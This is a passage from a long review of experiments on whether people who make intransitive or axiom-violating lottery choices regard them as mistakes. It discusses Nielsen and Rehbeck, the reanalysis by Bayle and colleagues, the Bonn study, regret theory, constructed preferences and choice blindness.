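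People who change their answers for no particular reason will also seem to respect transitivity and reject its control, because only two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles. Someone who switches at random from a cycle to another pattern has six chances in seven of ending up transitive, while someone who switches at random from a transitive pattern has two chances in seven of ending up in a cycle. This problem applies fully to only nine of the 41 violations, because the other 32 came from a longer list of choices, which is harder to correct by accident and on which nobody faced the control. But the control cannot measure aimless changes, and Nielsen and Rehbeck included no placebo revisions that could.

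### Transitivity beside the other axioms

Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people changed their lottery choices in 47 percent of violations, but this figure combines six axioms that people treated quite differently. First-order stochastic dominance accounts for 194 of the 468 violations. It requires a person to choose one lottery over another if, for any given amount, the first offers at least as good a chance of winning more than that amount. Participants selected this axiom 90 percent of the time, more often than any other, but changed their choices to fit it in only 29 percent of its violations.

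Participants were about as reluctant with independence, the axiom at issue when Savage revised his answers to Allais. They complied in 33 of 96 cases, half as often as with transitivity, and left the conflict unresolved in 45. The independence results alone give little reason to think that people usually correct their violations.

Nielsen and Rehbeck note that the three axioms whose violations people revised least all involve mixing lotteries. They could not tell whether people cared less about these axioms or found it harder to see how their choices broke them. A cycle is easier to grasp because the screen shows A over B, B over C and C over A, and participants need no arithmetic to see the circle.

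Nielsen and Rehbeck also studied independence online, with 500 participants. Here 75 percent selected the axiom and 25 percent selected its reverse, which served as the control. The gap was smaller than in the laboratory, where the figures were 83 and 14 percent. At the revision stage, people changed their lottery choices to comply in 31 percent of violations of each. Without the control, the figure for independence would have looked like modest support for the view that violations are mistakes, but the equal rate for the control removes that support.

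The online participants also took a cognitive reflection test, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. Low scorers were more likely to side with the independence axiom, though one would expect high scorers to be better at spotting and correcting their own mistakes. Among participants with below-average scores, 36 percent changed their lottery choices to fit independence and 17 percent gave up the axiom. Among those with above-average scores, 27 percent changed their choices and 30 percent gave up the axiom. Less reflective people may defer to a rule on the screen, or more reflective people may be readier to question one. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that the result is a correlation and hard to interpret, and they report no such comparison for transitivity.

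### Why wanting the rule did not mean following it

Across the six axioms, people who had selected an axiom broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had turned it down. The difference could easily be chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if people tended to follow the rules they endorse.

Endorsing transitivity might not affect a participant's choices. She endorsed it as a pattern of colored circles, but later saw two lotteries at a time, with no circles and no reminder. She could apply the rule only by recalling how she had answered one or two other problems among the 33. The gambler Tversky interviewed had the same difficulty, since he knew how he chose but not that his method could produce a cycle. Also, a participant with a settled ranking of the lotteries would choose transitively whether or not she had endorsed the rule.

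Turning down the rule is also weak evidence that someone rejects transitivity, because a person who approves of it may prefer to make her own choices. Only about 19 participants turned the rule down, and they probably included both people who rejected transitivity and people who saw no need for help.

More than 85 percent of the people who broke an axiom had selected it. This matters to the dispute over whether cycles are mistakes, because the violations would have looked deliberate if most had come from people who turned the axioms down. But about 85 percent of all participants selected each axiom, so this is roughly the share one would expect if selecting an axiom and breaking it were unrelated. The result shows that people often break rules they say they want, but it can't show that they regret it. Only the revision stage provides evidence about regret.

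### Conflicts that people left alone

People left the conflict as it was in more than a third of all violations, and in seven of the 41 violations of transitivity. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspected that effort explained this, and to test this they compared the first and last revision screens people saw.

| Version | Left alone on the first screen | Left alone on the last screen |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 31% | 40% |
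| $1 charge for choosing oneself | 33% | 65% |

The rise in the main experiment is small enough to be due to chance, but the rise in the version with the charge is far too large for that. People in that version selected more rules because doing so saved them money, so they had more conflicts to work through.

These participants seem to have gotten tired. They began at almost the same rate as everyone else, 33 against 31 percent, and fell behind later. If the only explanation were that they had selected some rules to save a dollar and did not care about the conflicts, they should have left more conflicts alone from the start.

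Fatigue is unlikely to explain everything, though. In the online study of independence, Nielsen and Rehbeck made participants say, for every conflict, whether they still wanted the rule and whether they wanted their own lottery choices or the rule's, so nobody could leave a conflict alone by doing nothing. Participants still kept both the rule and their choices 40 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent in the laboratory. Changing the choices took an extra step, so effort may have mattered a little here too. But many of these people apparently either wanted the rule in general and their own choice in this case, or didn't see the problem.

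### What the reanalysis corrected

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reran the original code on Nielsen and Rehbeck's data. They got the same proportions and statistical results and found no coding errors, but they objected to how Nielsen and Rehbeck had analyzed the data.

Nielsen and Rehbeck treated answers from the same person as independent, so a participant who broke the axioms a dozen times counted as 12 participants. They also gave more weight to axioms they tested more often, so stochastic dominance, with four problems, counted four times as much as an axiom with one. Finally, they compared proportions with a statistical test that Bayle and colleagues consider unsuitable.

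Their main comparison also left out the large share of conflicts that people did not resolve. People resolved 277 violations of the axioms, 79 percent of them by changing their lottery choices. For the control axioms, the figure was 25 of 69, or 36 percent. If we include the unresolved conflicts, the figures are 47 and 20 percent.

Bayle and colleagues instead gave each person a single score for each rule that she had selected and broken. Let *b* be the share of problems in which she broke the rule at first, and *a* the share in which she still broke it after changing her lotteries. Her score is

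(*b* − *a*) / *b*.

Someone who broke transitivity in two of three problems and then fixed one scores (2/3 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2, while someone who changed nothing scores 0. Bayle and colleagues compared scores for the axioms with scores for the controls, allowing for correlation among each person's scores.

The original result held across all six axioms combined, with people changing their lottery choices more often to fit an axiom than to fit its control. But when Bayle and colleagues looked at each axiom separately, the difference was reliable only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to pick A again when C is no longer available.

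Nielsen and Rehbeck's original percentages help to explain why the other four dropped out.

| Axiom | Complied with the axiom | Complied with its control | Reliable difference in the reanalysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 78% of 63 | 14% of 42 | Yes |
| Transitivity | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 | Yes |
| Consistency (the same answer when a problem is repeated) | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 | No |
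| Branch independence (changing an outcome that both lotteries share makes no difference) | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 | No |
| Independence | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 | No |
| First-order stochastic dominance | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 | No |

For consistency and branch independence, the gap between axiom and control is wide, but people broke the controls only seven and eight times, respectively, too few to establish a difference. Branch independence passes on Nielsen and Rehbeck's original method, though. For independence the gap is small, and for stochastic dominance it is reversed. Saying the result "failed" for four axioms therefore combines two with too little data and two for which the evidence points to little or no effect.

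Bayle and colleagues suggest that complexity explains the pattern, because people can see that they have broken a simple rule but struggle with rules about mixtures of lotteries. Consistency doesn't fit this explanation well, since it is perhaps the simplest rule of all, though the lack of data may be the reason. They also conclude that people who break independence are better understood as rejecting it. The counts offer little support for this. People gave up independence in only 15 of 96 cases, and three times as often they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it. If they kept both because they couldn't see the conflict, they hadn't rejected the rule.

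The support for transitivity does not depend on counting the same people several times or on ignoring those who did nothing. But the reanalysis used the same 110 participants, so it can't correct for anything peculiar about them or the lotteries they saw. Bayle and colleagues suspect that two of the three transitivity tests were so easy that any violations were probably lapses of attention.

### The replication with 451 people

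Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment online in March 2025, with 451 participants in the United States. They registered their plans in advance and tested only the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They changed most of the lotteries so that each violation would create a separate conflict. In the original experiment, the same pair of lotteries appeared in several conflicts, which made it unclear which choice a person should change.

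The direction of the main results held. People selected the axiom more often than its control, and those who selected it broke it about as often as those who did not (18 and 19 percent). People who broke the axiom changed their choices to fit it in 21 percent of cases on average, compared with 7 percent for the control. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

These levels were much lower than in the laboratory, where, by the same measure, participants had complied with the axiom 71 percent of the time and with its control 17 percent. The new participants still favored the axiom by about three to one, but most of them did not correct their violations. Bayle and colleagues attribute some of the drop to inattention online. Inattention can't easily explain all of it, because compliance with independence fell only from 34 to 31 percent between Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory and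 online studies.

More troubling, 51 percent of online participants selected the control, compared with 12 percent in the laboratory. Since 78 percent of online participants selected the axiom, at least 29 percent asked for both a rule and its reverse. Many of them can't have understood what they were asking for, so their later conflicts are weak evidence of whether they regarded their choices as mistakes.

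We don't know whether the result for transitivity would have shrunk in the same way. Bayle and colleagues decided not to rerun it because people rarely break transitivity or select its control, so there would be too few conflicts to compare. This reason isn't compelling given the laboratory data. About 12 people had selected the control for transitivity and at least 11 of them had broken it, while 13 people had selected and broken the control that Bayle and colleagues reran. Their calculation for the axiom they reran called for about 33 people who would break its control. If 11 percent of 451 participants had selected the control for transitivity, nearly all of those 50 or so people would have broken it by choosing transitively.

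## The view that some cycles are deliberate

Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people who had selected transitivity as a rule and then broken it usually changed their choices to fit it. This finding is compatible with the view that some cycles are deliberate, which requires only that a person can have a good reason to keep a cycle and that some people do keep theirs after seeing them. Veit notes in *What to make of intransitive preferences?* that cognitive scientists and biologists have found intransitive choices and judged some of them rational.

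### Regret

The best-known reason for keeping a cycle comes from regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982. In this theory, a person compares what an option pays with what the rejected option would have paid in the same event. Imagine a woman who has to choose between two of these lotteries at a time, when the three events are equally likely:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
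|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Y | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| Z | $30 | $10 | $20 |

If she takes X over Y, she ends up $10 behind in event 1, $10 behind in event 2 and $20 ahead in event 3. Counted dollar for dollar, these differences cancel out. But large gaps bother her disproportionately, so she counts a difference of *d* dollars as *d* × |*d*|. A gap of $20 then matters four times as much as a gap of $10, and her comparisons come out like this:

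X against Y: −100 − 100 + 400 = 200

Y against Z: −100 + 400 − 100 = 200

Z against X: 400 − 100 − 100 = 200

She prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by the same margin. She was paying attention and can explain each choice. When she sees the three choices side by side, she learns nothing new about how much a missed $20 would bother her. The cycle also does her little harm when she can see all three lotteries at once. In every event one lottery pays $30, and each lottery pays $20 less than that in one event and $10 less in another. She is therefore indifferent among the three, and a trader cannot charge her for switching.

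The argument depends on whether it makes sense to care what the other gamble would have paid. X, Y and Z all offer equal chances of $10, $20 and $30, so a critic can say she is choosing between copies of the same gamble, and that money she did not win is not part of what she gets. She can reply that regret is as real as the disappointment of winning only $10. As Herweg and colleagues note, economists still disagree about whether it is rational to avoid regret.

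A cycle also appears if large gaps matter less than their size would suggest. Someone who looks only at which lottery pays more in each event, and ignores by how much, takes Y over X because Y pays more in two events out of three, and ends up with the same cycle backwards. May's students seemed to do the same with attributes in place of events, choosing whichever marriage partner was better on two out of three. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) argues more generally from the premise that the importance of a difference need not grow in proportion to its size. He concludes that rationality requires transitive preferences only in some cases.

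Few people may have preferences like these, though. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, measured how regret affected each participant and then gave that person choices designed to bring out a cycle, but still saw only a few cycles. *Risky Decision Making* reports a test of another possible cause, that people simplify lotteries before comparing them. It uses a statistical model to separate real preferences from errors, and reports that very few participants, if any, had truly intransitive preferences.

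People make more errors when two lotteries are close in value, so errors around a transitive ranking could produce lopsided patterns that look like deliberate cycles. *Do intransitive choices reflect genuinely context-dependent preferences?* reports an experiment that again produced cycles in choices between risky prospects, and an analysis that counts against the error explanation.

### Majorities

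A person can also have a duty to apply a rule that produces cycles. Suppose a trustee must choose between parts of an estate for three siblings, and she always picks what most of them want.

| Sibling | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | House | Land | Cash |
| Ben | Land | Cash | House |
| Clara | Cash | House | Land |

Suppose a trustee has promised to follow the majority preference of three siblings. Anna and Clara prefer the house to the land, Anna and Ben prefer the land to the cash, and Ben and Clara prefer the cash to the house. The trustee's choices therefore form a cycle, and reversing any one of them would overrule two siblings to please one. If someone showed her the cycle, she could reasonably answer that she was keeping her promise.

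In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe several settings in which a justified rule leads to cycles, including choice on behalf of a group. They stress that this can happen even when the chooser is reflective and the situation is transparent. The trustee is their clearest kind of case because she has a moral reason to keep each choice. But her choices are based on her promise rather than her own tastes, so they provide little evidence about whether she would stand by a cycle when choosing for herself.

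### When the same option is not the same

Another defense is that the choices do not form a cycle at all. In a well-known example from the philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because turning down the mountains to stay home would be cowardly.

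Maurice seems to have a cycle of three options. But staying home is cowardly only when he could have gone climbing, so perhaps he has four options, which he ranks as follows:

1. staying home when the alternative was Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying home when the alternative was mountaineering

This ranking is transitive and agrees with all three of his choices. The woman with the lotteries could redescribe her options in the same way. Taking X after rejecting Y exposes her to different regrets from taking X after rejecting Z, so she could count these as different options. She would then have six options instead of three, and since each would appear in only one of her choices, transitivity would never apply.

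Anyone can redescribe their options this way. The employer with the unreliable test scores could say that hiring A instead of B is a different option from hiring A instead of C, and so could somebody who had chosen by flipping a coin. If every change of alternative makes a new option, then no set of pairwise choices can violate transitivity, and calling a person transitive gives no information about them. *Intransitive Choices* (1996) mentions the argument that redescription can remove many violations, but it keeps the options as they are and represents the context of a choice explicitly. This leads to conclusions far from the standard account of rational behavior.

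Broome's answer was to limit redescription by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be such a difference, but the bare fact that B was the alternative is not. This keeps transitivity from becoming an empty requirement, but someone has to judge which differences qualify, and the choices themselves can't settle that. Two people could therefore agree about everything Maurice did and felt and still disagree about whether he violated transitivity.

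The disagreement matters for experiments with a revision stage. Someone who looks at her supposed cycle and thinks "but those aren't the same option" can keep every choice and still endorse transitivity, because she objects only to the experimenter's description of her options. If the experimenter records only her choices and her view of transitivity, she will appear to have left a contradiction unresolved.

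People can also learn about an option from what it is compared with. *Testing Transitivity* (2021) lists work by Johannes Müller-Trede, Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie (2015) among studies of how context might lead to cycles. Someone buying her first microscope, for example, may not know whether a magnification of 400 is high or low, so she judges it partly by the other microscope on the shelf. The same model may look powerful beside a weak one and ordinary beside a strong one. If her view of each microscope changes from pair to pair, she can choose in a cycle without being careless.

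This kind of cycle should be less stable than one based on regret. Once the buyer sees all three microscopes together, she has all the information that the separate pairs gave her and no reason to use only part of it. She should then settle on a ranking, although her first choices were reasonable given what she knew. The woman who minds large regrets learns nothing new and should keep her cycle. So a person who revises may not have made a blameworthy mistake, and a defender of deliberate cycles should expect to find them mainly where people already understand the options.

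### Choosing well in the problem at hand

The economist Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge*, argues against requiring choices to be consistent. He thinks advice should help a person do well in the choice she actually faces, and that she need not care whether it fits with what she would do in other, hypothetical situations. He points out that Savage said little about why people should want consistency, beyond reporting his own discomfort at a cycle.

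Manski accepts one requirement for a person who does not know how likely different events are. She should not choose an option if another is at least as good in every event and better in some. He calls the inferior option weakly dominated. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A also dominates C, so following this rule makes her choices among the three transitive. Where no option dominates another, Manski considers transitivity optional.

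He illustrates this with a farmer who has three identical fields. In the first the farmer can plant corn or soy, in the second he can plant soy or leave the land fallow, and in the third he can plant corn or leave the land fallow. Corn earns 2 per field in conditions that suit corn and loses 1 in conditions that suit soy. Soy does the opposite, and fallow land earns nothing. The farmer has eight possible plans:

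| Field 1, field 2, field 3 | Total profit if conditions suit corn | Total profit if conditions suit soy | Cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, soy, corn | 3 | 0 | No |
| Corn, soy, fallow | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Corn, fallow, corn | 4 | −2 | No |
| Corn, fallow, fallow | 2 | −1 | No |
| Soy, soy, corn | 0 | 3 | No |
| Soy, soy, fallow | −2 | 4 | No |
| Soy, fallow, corn | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Soy, fallow, fallow | −1 | 2 | No |

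Only two plans are dominated, and neither is a cycle. "Corn, soy, corn" always earns more than "corn, fallow, fallow", and "soy, soy, corn" always earns more than "soy, fallow, fallow". Manski would let the farmer choose any of the other six. If the farmer wants the best worst-case result, he should pick one of the cycles, because only they guarantee a profit. He should also pick a cycle if he wants to minimize his largest possible regret.

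The example is sound, but the farmer's cycle comes from spreading his risk. He plants one field with corn and one with soy because he will collect the combined profit from all his fields. He might not choose soy over fallow land, fallow land over corn and corn over soy if he had only one field and faced only one of these choices. Savage defines preference by a choice between two options on their own, so the farmer may have no cyclical preferences.

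Laboratory participants usually cannot spread their risk in this way, because experimenters pay them for one decision drawn at random. Manski also considers a person who must commit to a choice from each pair of options but will face only one pair, which is close to the participants' situation. He again finds that transitivity need not hold unless dominance ranks the options. His argument here is only that each choice can be reasonable on its own. Unlike regret, it gives the person no positive reason to want the cycle.

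Transitivity has an advantage when decisions unfold in stages. *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences* (LaValle and Fishburn, 1988) compares three procedures for making such decisions. The procedures lead to the same choices when preferences are transitive, but when preferences are intransitive, each can give a clear answer that differs radically from the others. LaValle and Fishburn say that one can take this as an argument for transitivity. Manski could respond that a person who really faces a series of decisions should plan for the whole series, since it is part of her problem.

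Manski admits that no theorem can show that his introspection is better than Savage's. Experiments can test whether other people share Savage's discomfort.

### The Bonn experiment

Herweg and colleagues tried to give people reasonable grounds for breaking an axiom and then tested whether those people would stand by the violation. In November 2022 they ran sessions at the University of Bonn with 349 people, mostly undergraduates. The sessions lasted about 90 minutes, and participants earned €25.95 on average. The researchers registered their plans in advance. In the 2024 version of their article, they report two small departures from those plans. They dropped a comparison between groups and reworded a hypothesis after finding a flaw in it.

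Like Nielsen and Rehbeck, they asked participants to choose axioms, then lotteries, and then whether to revise anything. One decision drawn at random determined each person's pay for this part of the session. The four axioms were transitivity, consistency, branch independence and first-order stochastic dominance. The instructions called each one a "choice assistant", partly because the researchers worried that German students might feel obliged to follow anything called a rule.

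Herweg and colleagues left out control axioms, which might have made the real axioms look more appealing, and relied on Nielsen and Rehbeck's evidence that people's selections reflect what they want.

The instructions explained transitivity with an ice cream example, in which someone who likes yogurt better than pistachio, and pistachio better than cherry, would get yogurt instead of cherry. The example is clear, but it favors the axiom because ice cream flavors don't pay different amounts in different events, so they give nobody a reason to feel the regret that makes a cycle attractive.

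Participants then made 20 choices between lotteries. Sixteen of these tested the axioms, and the other four supplied preferences that a choice assistant could use if it came to choose for someone. Six of the sixteen formed two triples that could reveal a cycle. The researchers based both triples on an experiment by Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden (1991), and doubled the payments in the one below:

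| | Event 1 (30%) | Event 2 (40%) | Event 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Compromise | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Certain amount | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who dislikes regret may choose the compromise over the long shot, because the long shot could leave her with €5 when she might have had €14. She may choose the certain amount over the compromise, because the compromise could leave her with €3 when she might have had €9. But she may then choose the long shot over the certain amount, because the certain amount exposes her to the largest regret, receiving €9 when she might have had €24. In the 1991 experiment, 21 of the 100 participants chose in exactly this cycle.

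Regret does not guarantee a cycle. If a person applies the *d* × |*d*| rule directly to the euros, the compromise beats both of the other lotteries, so there is no cycle. The cycle appears if extra money also matters less to her the more she has. For example, if she values each payment at its square root and applies the same rule to the differences, the compromise beats the long shot by 0.43, the certain amount beats the compromise by 0.10, and the long shot beats the certain amount by 0.67. The margin of 0.10 is narrow, so someone slightly more willing to take risks, with the same dislike of regret, would choose transitively.

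Herweg and colleagues showed the lotteries in different ways to different people:

- 122 people saw a matrix like the table above, which makes it easy to compare payments in the same event.
- 115 people saw a verbal list of the payments, each with the numbers on which it would be paid. They could work out how the payments lined up, but with more effort.
- 112 people saw a stripped-down list of payments and probabilities, in the format that Nielsen and Rehbeck had used. It did not reveal how the payments lined up.

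At the revision stage, everyone saw their answers again, including people whose answers contained no conflict. Revisions by these people were placebo revisions, which show how often people change answers that nobody has challenged. Participants saw all their choices on an axiom together, so they had to consider both triples before deciding what to do about transitivity. A short text reminded them what they had chosen and which lottery the assistant would have selected, but did not tell them that their choices were inconsistent. To change the lotteries, the assistant or both, they had to click a button marked "Make Changes".

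### What counted as deliberate

For each person and axiom, Herweg and colleagues asked whether she had broken the axiom at first, whether she wanted it in the end, and whether her final choices still broke it. They used the answers to sort the cases as follows:

| Broke the axiom at first? | Wants it in the end? | Breaks it in the end? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | No | No violation |
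| Yes | Yes | No | Mistake |
| Yes | No | Yes | Intentional violation |
| Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Yes or no | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The classification did not depend on a participant's first decision about the assistant, so someone who turned it down, made cyclic choices and then changed nothing counted as an intentional violator.

Across the four axioms, excluding the stripped-down display, 30 percent of the clear violations were mistakes and nearly 70 percent were intentional. Herweg and colleagues also classified people as deliberate violators if they treated all their violations as intentional, and as mistaken violators if they treated them all as mistakes. Of the people they could classify, 24 percent never broke an axiom, 24 percent broke axioms only by mistake, and 52 percent did so only on purpose.

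These figures leave out many participants, because Herweg and colleagues could not classify 55 percent of the 237 people who saw the matrix or verbal display. When they take each axiom separately, they report that 15.5 percent of cases are unclear, but most of the cases counted involve no violation. Their percentages imply that participants broke an axiom in about 380 cases and that about 140 of these, or 37 percent, were unclear.

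### Deliberate cycles in Bonn

For transitivity, Herweg and colleagues found no reliable difference between the matrix and verbal displays and combined them.

| | Matrix and verbal displays (237 people) | Stripped-down display (112 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected transitivity at the start | 68% | 74% |
| Chose in a cycle at least once | 28% | 45% |
| Intentional share of the clear violations | 73% | 83% |

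In the combined group, 67 people made a cycle. The reported percentages imply that 30 of them (45 percent) clearly stood by it, keeping a cycle and not wanting the axiom, while 11 (16 percent) clearly rejected it, removing their cycles and wanting the axiom. The other 26 (39 percent) did something unclear and could belong to either group. The 73 percent is 30 of the 41 clear cases, and with so few, the standard 95 percent interval runs from about 58 to 84 percent.

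This is better evidence for deliberate cycles than the interviews and early experiments. Participants saw their choices beside the axiom, nobody argued with them, and more of them stood by their cycles than gave them up. The placebo revisions also give little sign of aimless changes, since people who had at first respected an axiom went on to break it in fewer than 0.8 percent of cases.

Some intentional violations may not reflect a rejection of the axiom. In 71 percent of intentional violations, across all four axioms, the person had turned down the axiom at the start and never changed her mind. Some of these people probably rejected the axiom, but others may have approved of it and preferred to choose for themselves. If such a person made a cycle by accident and clicked through the revision screens without changing anything, she would count as an intentional violator.

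Herweg and colleagues considered whether people had become too tired to change anything. They note that people gave up or adopted an axiom in 29 percent of the intentional violations but in only 3 percent of the mistakes. The 29 percent are the most convincing cases of deliberate violation, since these people had wanted the axiom, saw that their choices broke it, and made the effort to drop it. The comparison is weak evidence about the other 71 percent, who had nothing to change.

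Among people who had selected the axiom at the start, the intentional share of clear violations of transitivity falls from 73 to 43 percent. Mistakes therefore slightly outnumber deliberate cycles in this group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The article seems to have swapped the group sizes for transitivity and consistency here, but the figure for consistency is 45 percent, so the conclusion would be the same.

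Under the stripped-down display, people who had selected the transitivity axiom faced 42 conflicts between it and their choices. They gave up the axiom in 31 percent of these, left everything as it was in 64 percent, and changed something but stayed in conflict in 5 percent. Nobody changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom, which counts against the view that people give up a cycle as soon as they see it. But in most conflicts they did not give up transitivity either, and keeping both a cycle and the rule against it does not show that the cycle was deliberate.

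Regret does not seem to explain why people kept their cycles. Participants given the stripped-down display could not see how the payments lined up, so they had little basis for anticipating regret. If regret were the main cause, they should have made fewer cycles, but they made more (45 percent versus 28 percent), a difference too large to put down to chance. Regret also predicts cycles in one particular direction, whereas a violation of transitivity can run in either.

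The rates also resemble what careless or indifferent people would produce. Someone who flips a coin for every answer has a 44 percent chance of making at least one cycle in two triples, almost exactly the rate under the stripped-down display. People with transitive preferences who answer one question in five wrongly have a 29 percent chance, about the rate under the other displays. This doesn't prove that participants chose at random, since real preferences could produce the same rates.

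Indifference would explain both the cycles and the reluctance to revise them. In the triple above, the long shot and the compromise both pay €10.70 on average, and someone who cares little which she gets has no reason to click a button to change her answer. If she also prefers to choose for herself, she looks just like someone who has thought about transitivity and rejected it. Savage's test would help tell them apart by adding a few cents to the lottery she rejected in each of her three choices. Switching every time would show that she had been nearly indifferent, while holding out would be much stronger evidence that she meant her cycle.

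## The view that revising a choice creates a preference

Someone who switches lotteries for a few extra cents may have no ranking for a revision to uncover. The third view extends this point beyond cases of indifference. It holds that people often work out what they prefer only when asked, and that an experimenter who invites them to revise is asking again. When the employer gives up his cycle and hires B, he may have wanted B all along, or he may have come to want B because he had to choose someone. A person who keeps her cycle may also be making up her mind for the first time.

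### Preferences that people form when asked

The psychologist Paul Slovic and others argue that people construct many of their preferences as they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind. His experiments with Lichtenstein fit this idea, because people favored one bet when they chose and the other when they set prices. Either at least one way of asking distorted a value people had stored for each bet, or they had no stored value and each way of asking helped to produce its own answer. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, in *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, argue similarly that attitudes to risk are not stable. People in their experiment chose between gambles and sure amounts, and changing the spacing of the sure amounts could reverse their preferences.

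Constructed preferences can still be orderly. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes experiments in which Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had people think about digits of their social security numbers before saying what they would pay for goods such as a bottle of wine. The digits strongly affected the amounts, and people's later valuations could stay consistent with those arbitrary first amounts. In research on pain, people consistently paid more to avoid the worse of two pains, but the amount they paid to avoid a given pain depended on the other pain on offer and on how much cash they had.

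So if a participant revises her intransitive choices into a ranking and sticks to it for the rest of the session, she may only be staying consistent with an answer she has just made up.

### The rational self behind the errors

Many economists who study mistaken choices assume instead that people already have a preference before they revise a choice. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, argue that people choose badly because they lack attention, information, mental capacity or self-control, and that policy should make them better off "as judged by themselves". To find out what people would judge better, economists try to work out what those people would choose without these failings. They call the results latent preferences and usually assume that these preferences are consistent.

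In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this approach for relying on an "inner rational agent", a self whose orderly preferences are hidden by error. Dietrich and colleagues, who include Sugden, share the criticism and object that the economists have generally not explained what error-free reasoning is or why it would lead to consistent preferences. Even Kahneman and Tversky, who in 1979 expected people to correct their intransitive preferences once they noticed them, did not describe how people would do it.

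The employer may still ignore differences of three points when he is rested, knows all the facts about the test and has as much time as he likes. Removing his failings may therefore not make his choices transitive. The criticism is weaker when the intransitivity comes from an ordinary slip. If he misread a score, we can correct it and see which choice to change without a theory of an inner self.

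### What Savage's reasoning achieved

Savage described how he corrected himself in Allais's problem. Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct his reasoning with a theory by the philosopher John Broome. In this theory, a person reasons when she calls to mind attitudes she already has and forms a new one by a rule that seems right to her. She might think, "Rather A than B. Rather B than C. So, rather A than C." Reasoning of this kind can add preferences but cannot remove them.

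This is a problem for anyone whose preferences form a cycle. A woman who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can use the rule above to conclude that she prefers A to C. By the same rule, her preferences for B over C and C over A lead her to prefer B to A, and her preferences for C over A and A over B lead her to prefer C to B. She started with three preferences and now has six, two contradictory ones for each pair of options. To end up with a ranking, she has to lose three of them, and she cannot work out which by reasoning.

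Savage reported that when he contemplated a cycle in his preferences, he found that at least one of them was no longer there. Dietrich and colleagues take this literally. On their account, an automatic process removed the preference, and he only noticed that it was gone.

They find the same thing in his response to Allais, which they divide into four steps:

1. Savage saw the gambles as lists of prizes and probabilities, and intuitively preferred Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.
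2. He then pictured the hundred tickets. Supposing that one of tickets 1 to 11 came up, he intuitively preferred Gamble 3. For the other tickets he was indifferent.
3. He combined these attitudes and concluded that he preferred Gamble 3 overall.
4. He now held two contradictory preferences, and the one for Gamble 4 gave way.

Only the third step is reasoning, and its conclusion is no more secure than the intuition about tickets 1 to 11 on which it rests. Still, Dietrich and colleagues credit Savage with describing how a person can come to satisfy an axiom, which many theorists do not do. He followed a rule that seemed right to him, and did not argue that rationality required him to prefer Gamble 3. Other people could do the same, so teaching decision theory can make sense.

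To correct someone else's choice, however, an economist needs to find an error in how that person formed it, by standards that nearly everyone accepts. Dietrich and colleagues look for such an error in Savage's preference for Gamble 4 and find none. He had not reasoned at all, so he had not reasoned badly, and he had not lost control of himself. He also knew every prize and probability, and according to his own theory nothing else about the gambles mattered, not even which tickets carried which prizes.

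Savage's two preferences differed in how he was looking at the problem when he formed them. He trusted the version with tickets, which is natural for someone whose theory describes every decision in that form. Another person might go through all four steps with an economist's help and find that her new preference for Gamble 3 is the one that disappears. Or she might give up Gamble 4 but want it again as soon as she went back to the probabilities.

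Savage's car radio example has the same gap. He assumes that the buyer misjudges the radio's price when it feels small beside the car's price, not when it feels large on its own. Dietrich and colleagues point out that economists often assume the reverse when they explain why people are so cautious about small bets, saying that people are too sensitive to small sums considered alone.

A screen that shows three cyclic choices side by side is also just one way of looking at them. A participant who trusts it more than the separate screens on which she first chose has a reason to go by the choices she makes there, but an experimenter cannot assume that she trusts it more.

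### Defending choices one never made

Some experimenters have tested how firmly people stand by their choices by deceiving them about what they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

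People noticed the switch at once in 46 of 354 cases, or 13 percent. Including those reported only later, they noticed at most 26 percent of the switches. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Most of those who missed the switch explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down. Some explanations could not have described the original choice because they praised something only the rejected woman had, such as earrings. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch judged them to be as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

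*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) reports a later experiment in which 40 people chose between faces, explained and rated some of their choices, and then chose from the same pairs again. They noticed about a third of the switches, some only when questioned at the end.

| First choice | Chose the same face again |
|---|---|
| Not switched | 93% |
| Switched, all cases | 57% |
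| Switched and noticed | 83% |
| Switched and not noticed | 44% |

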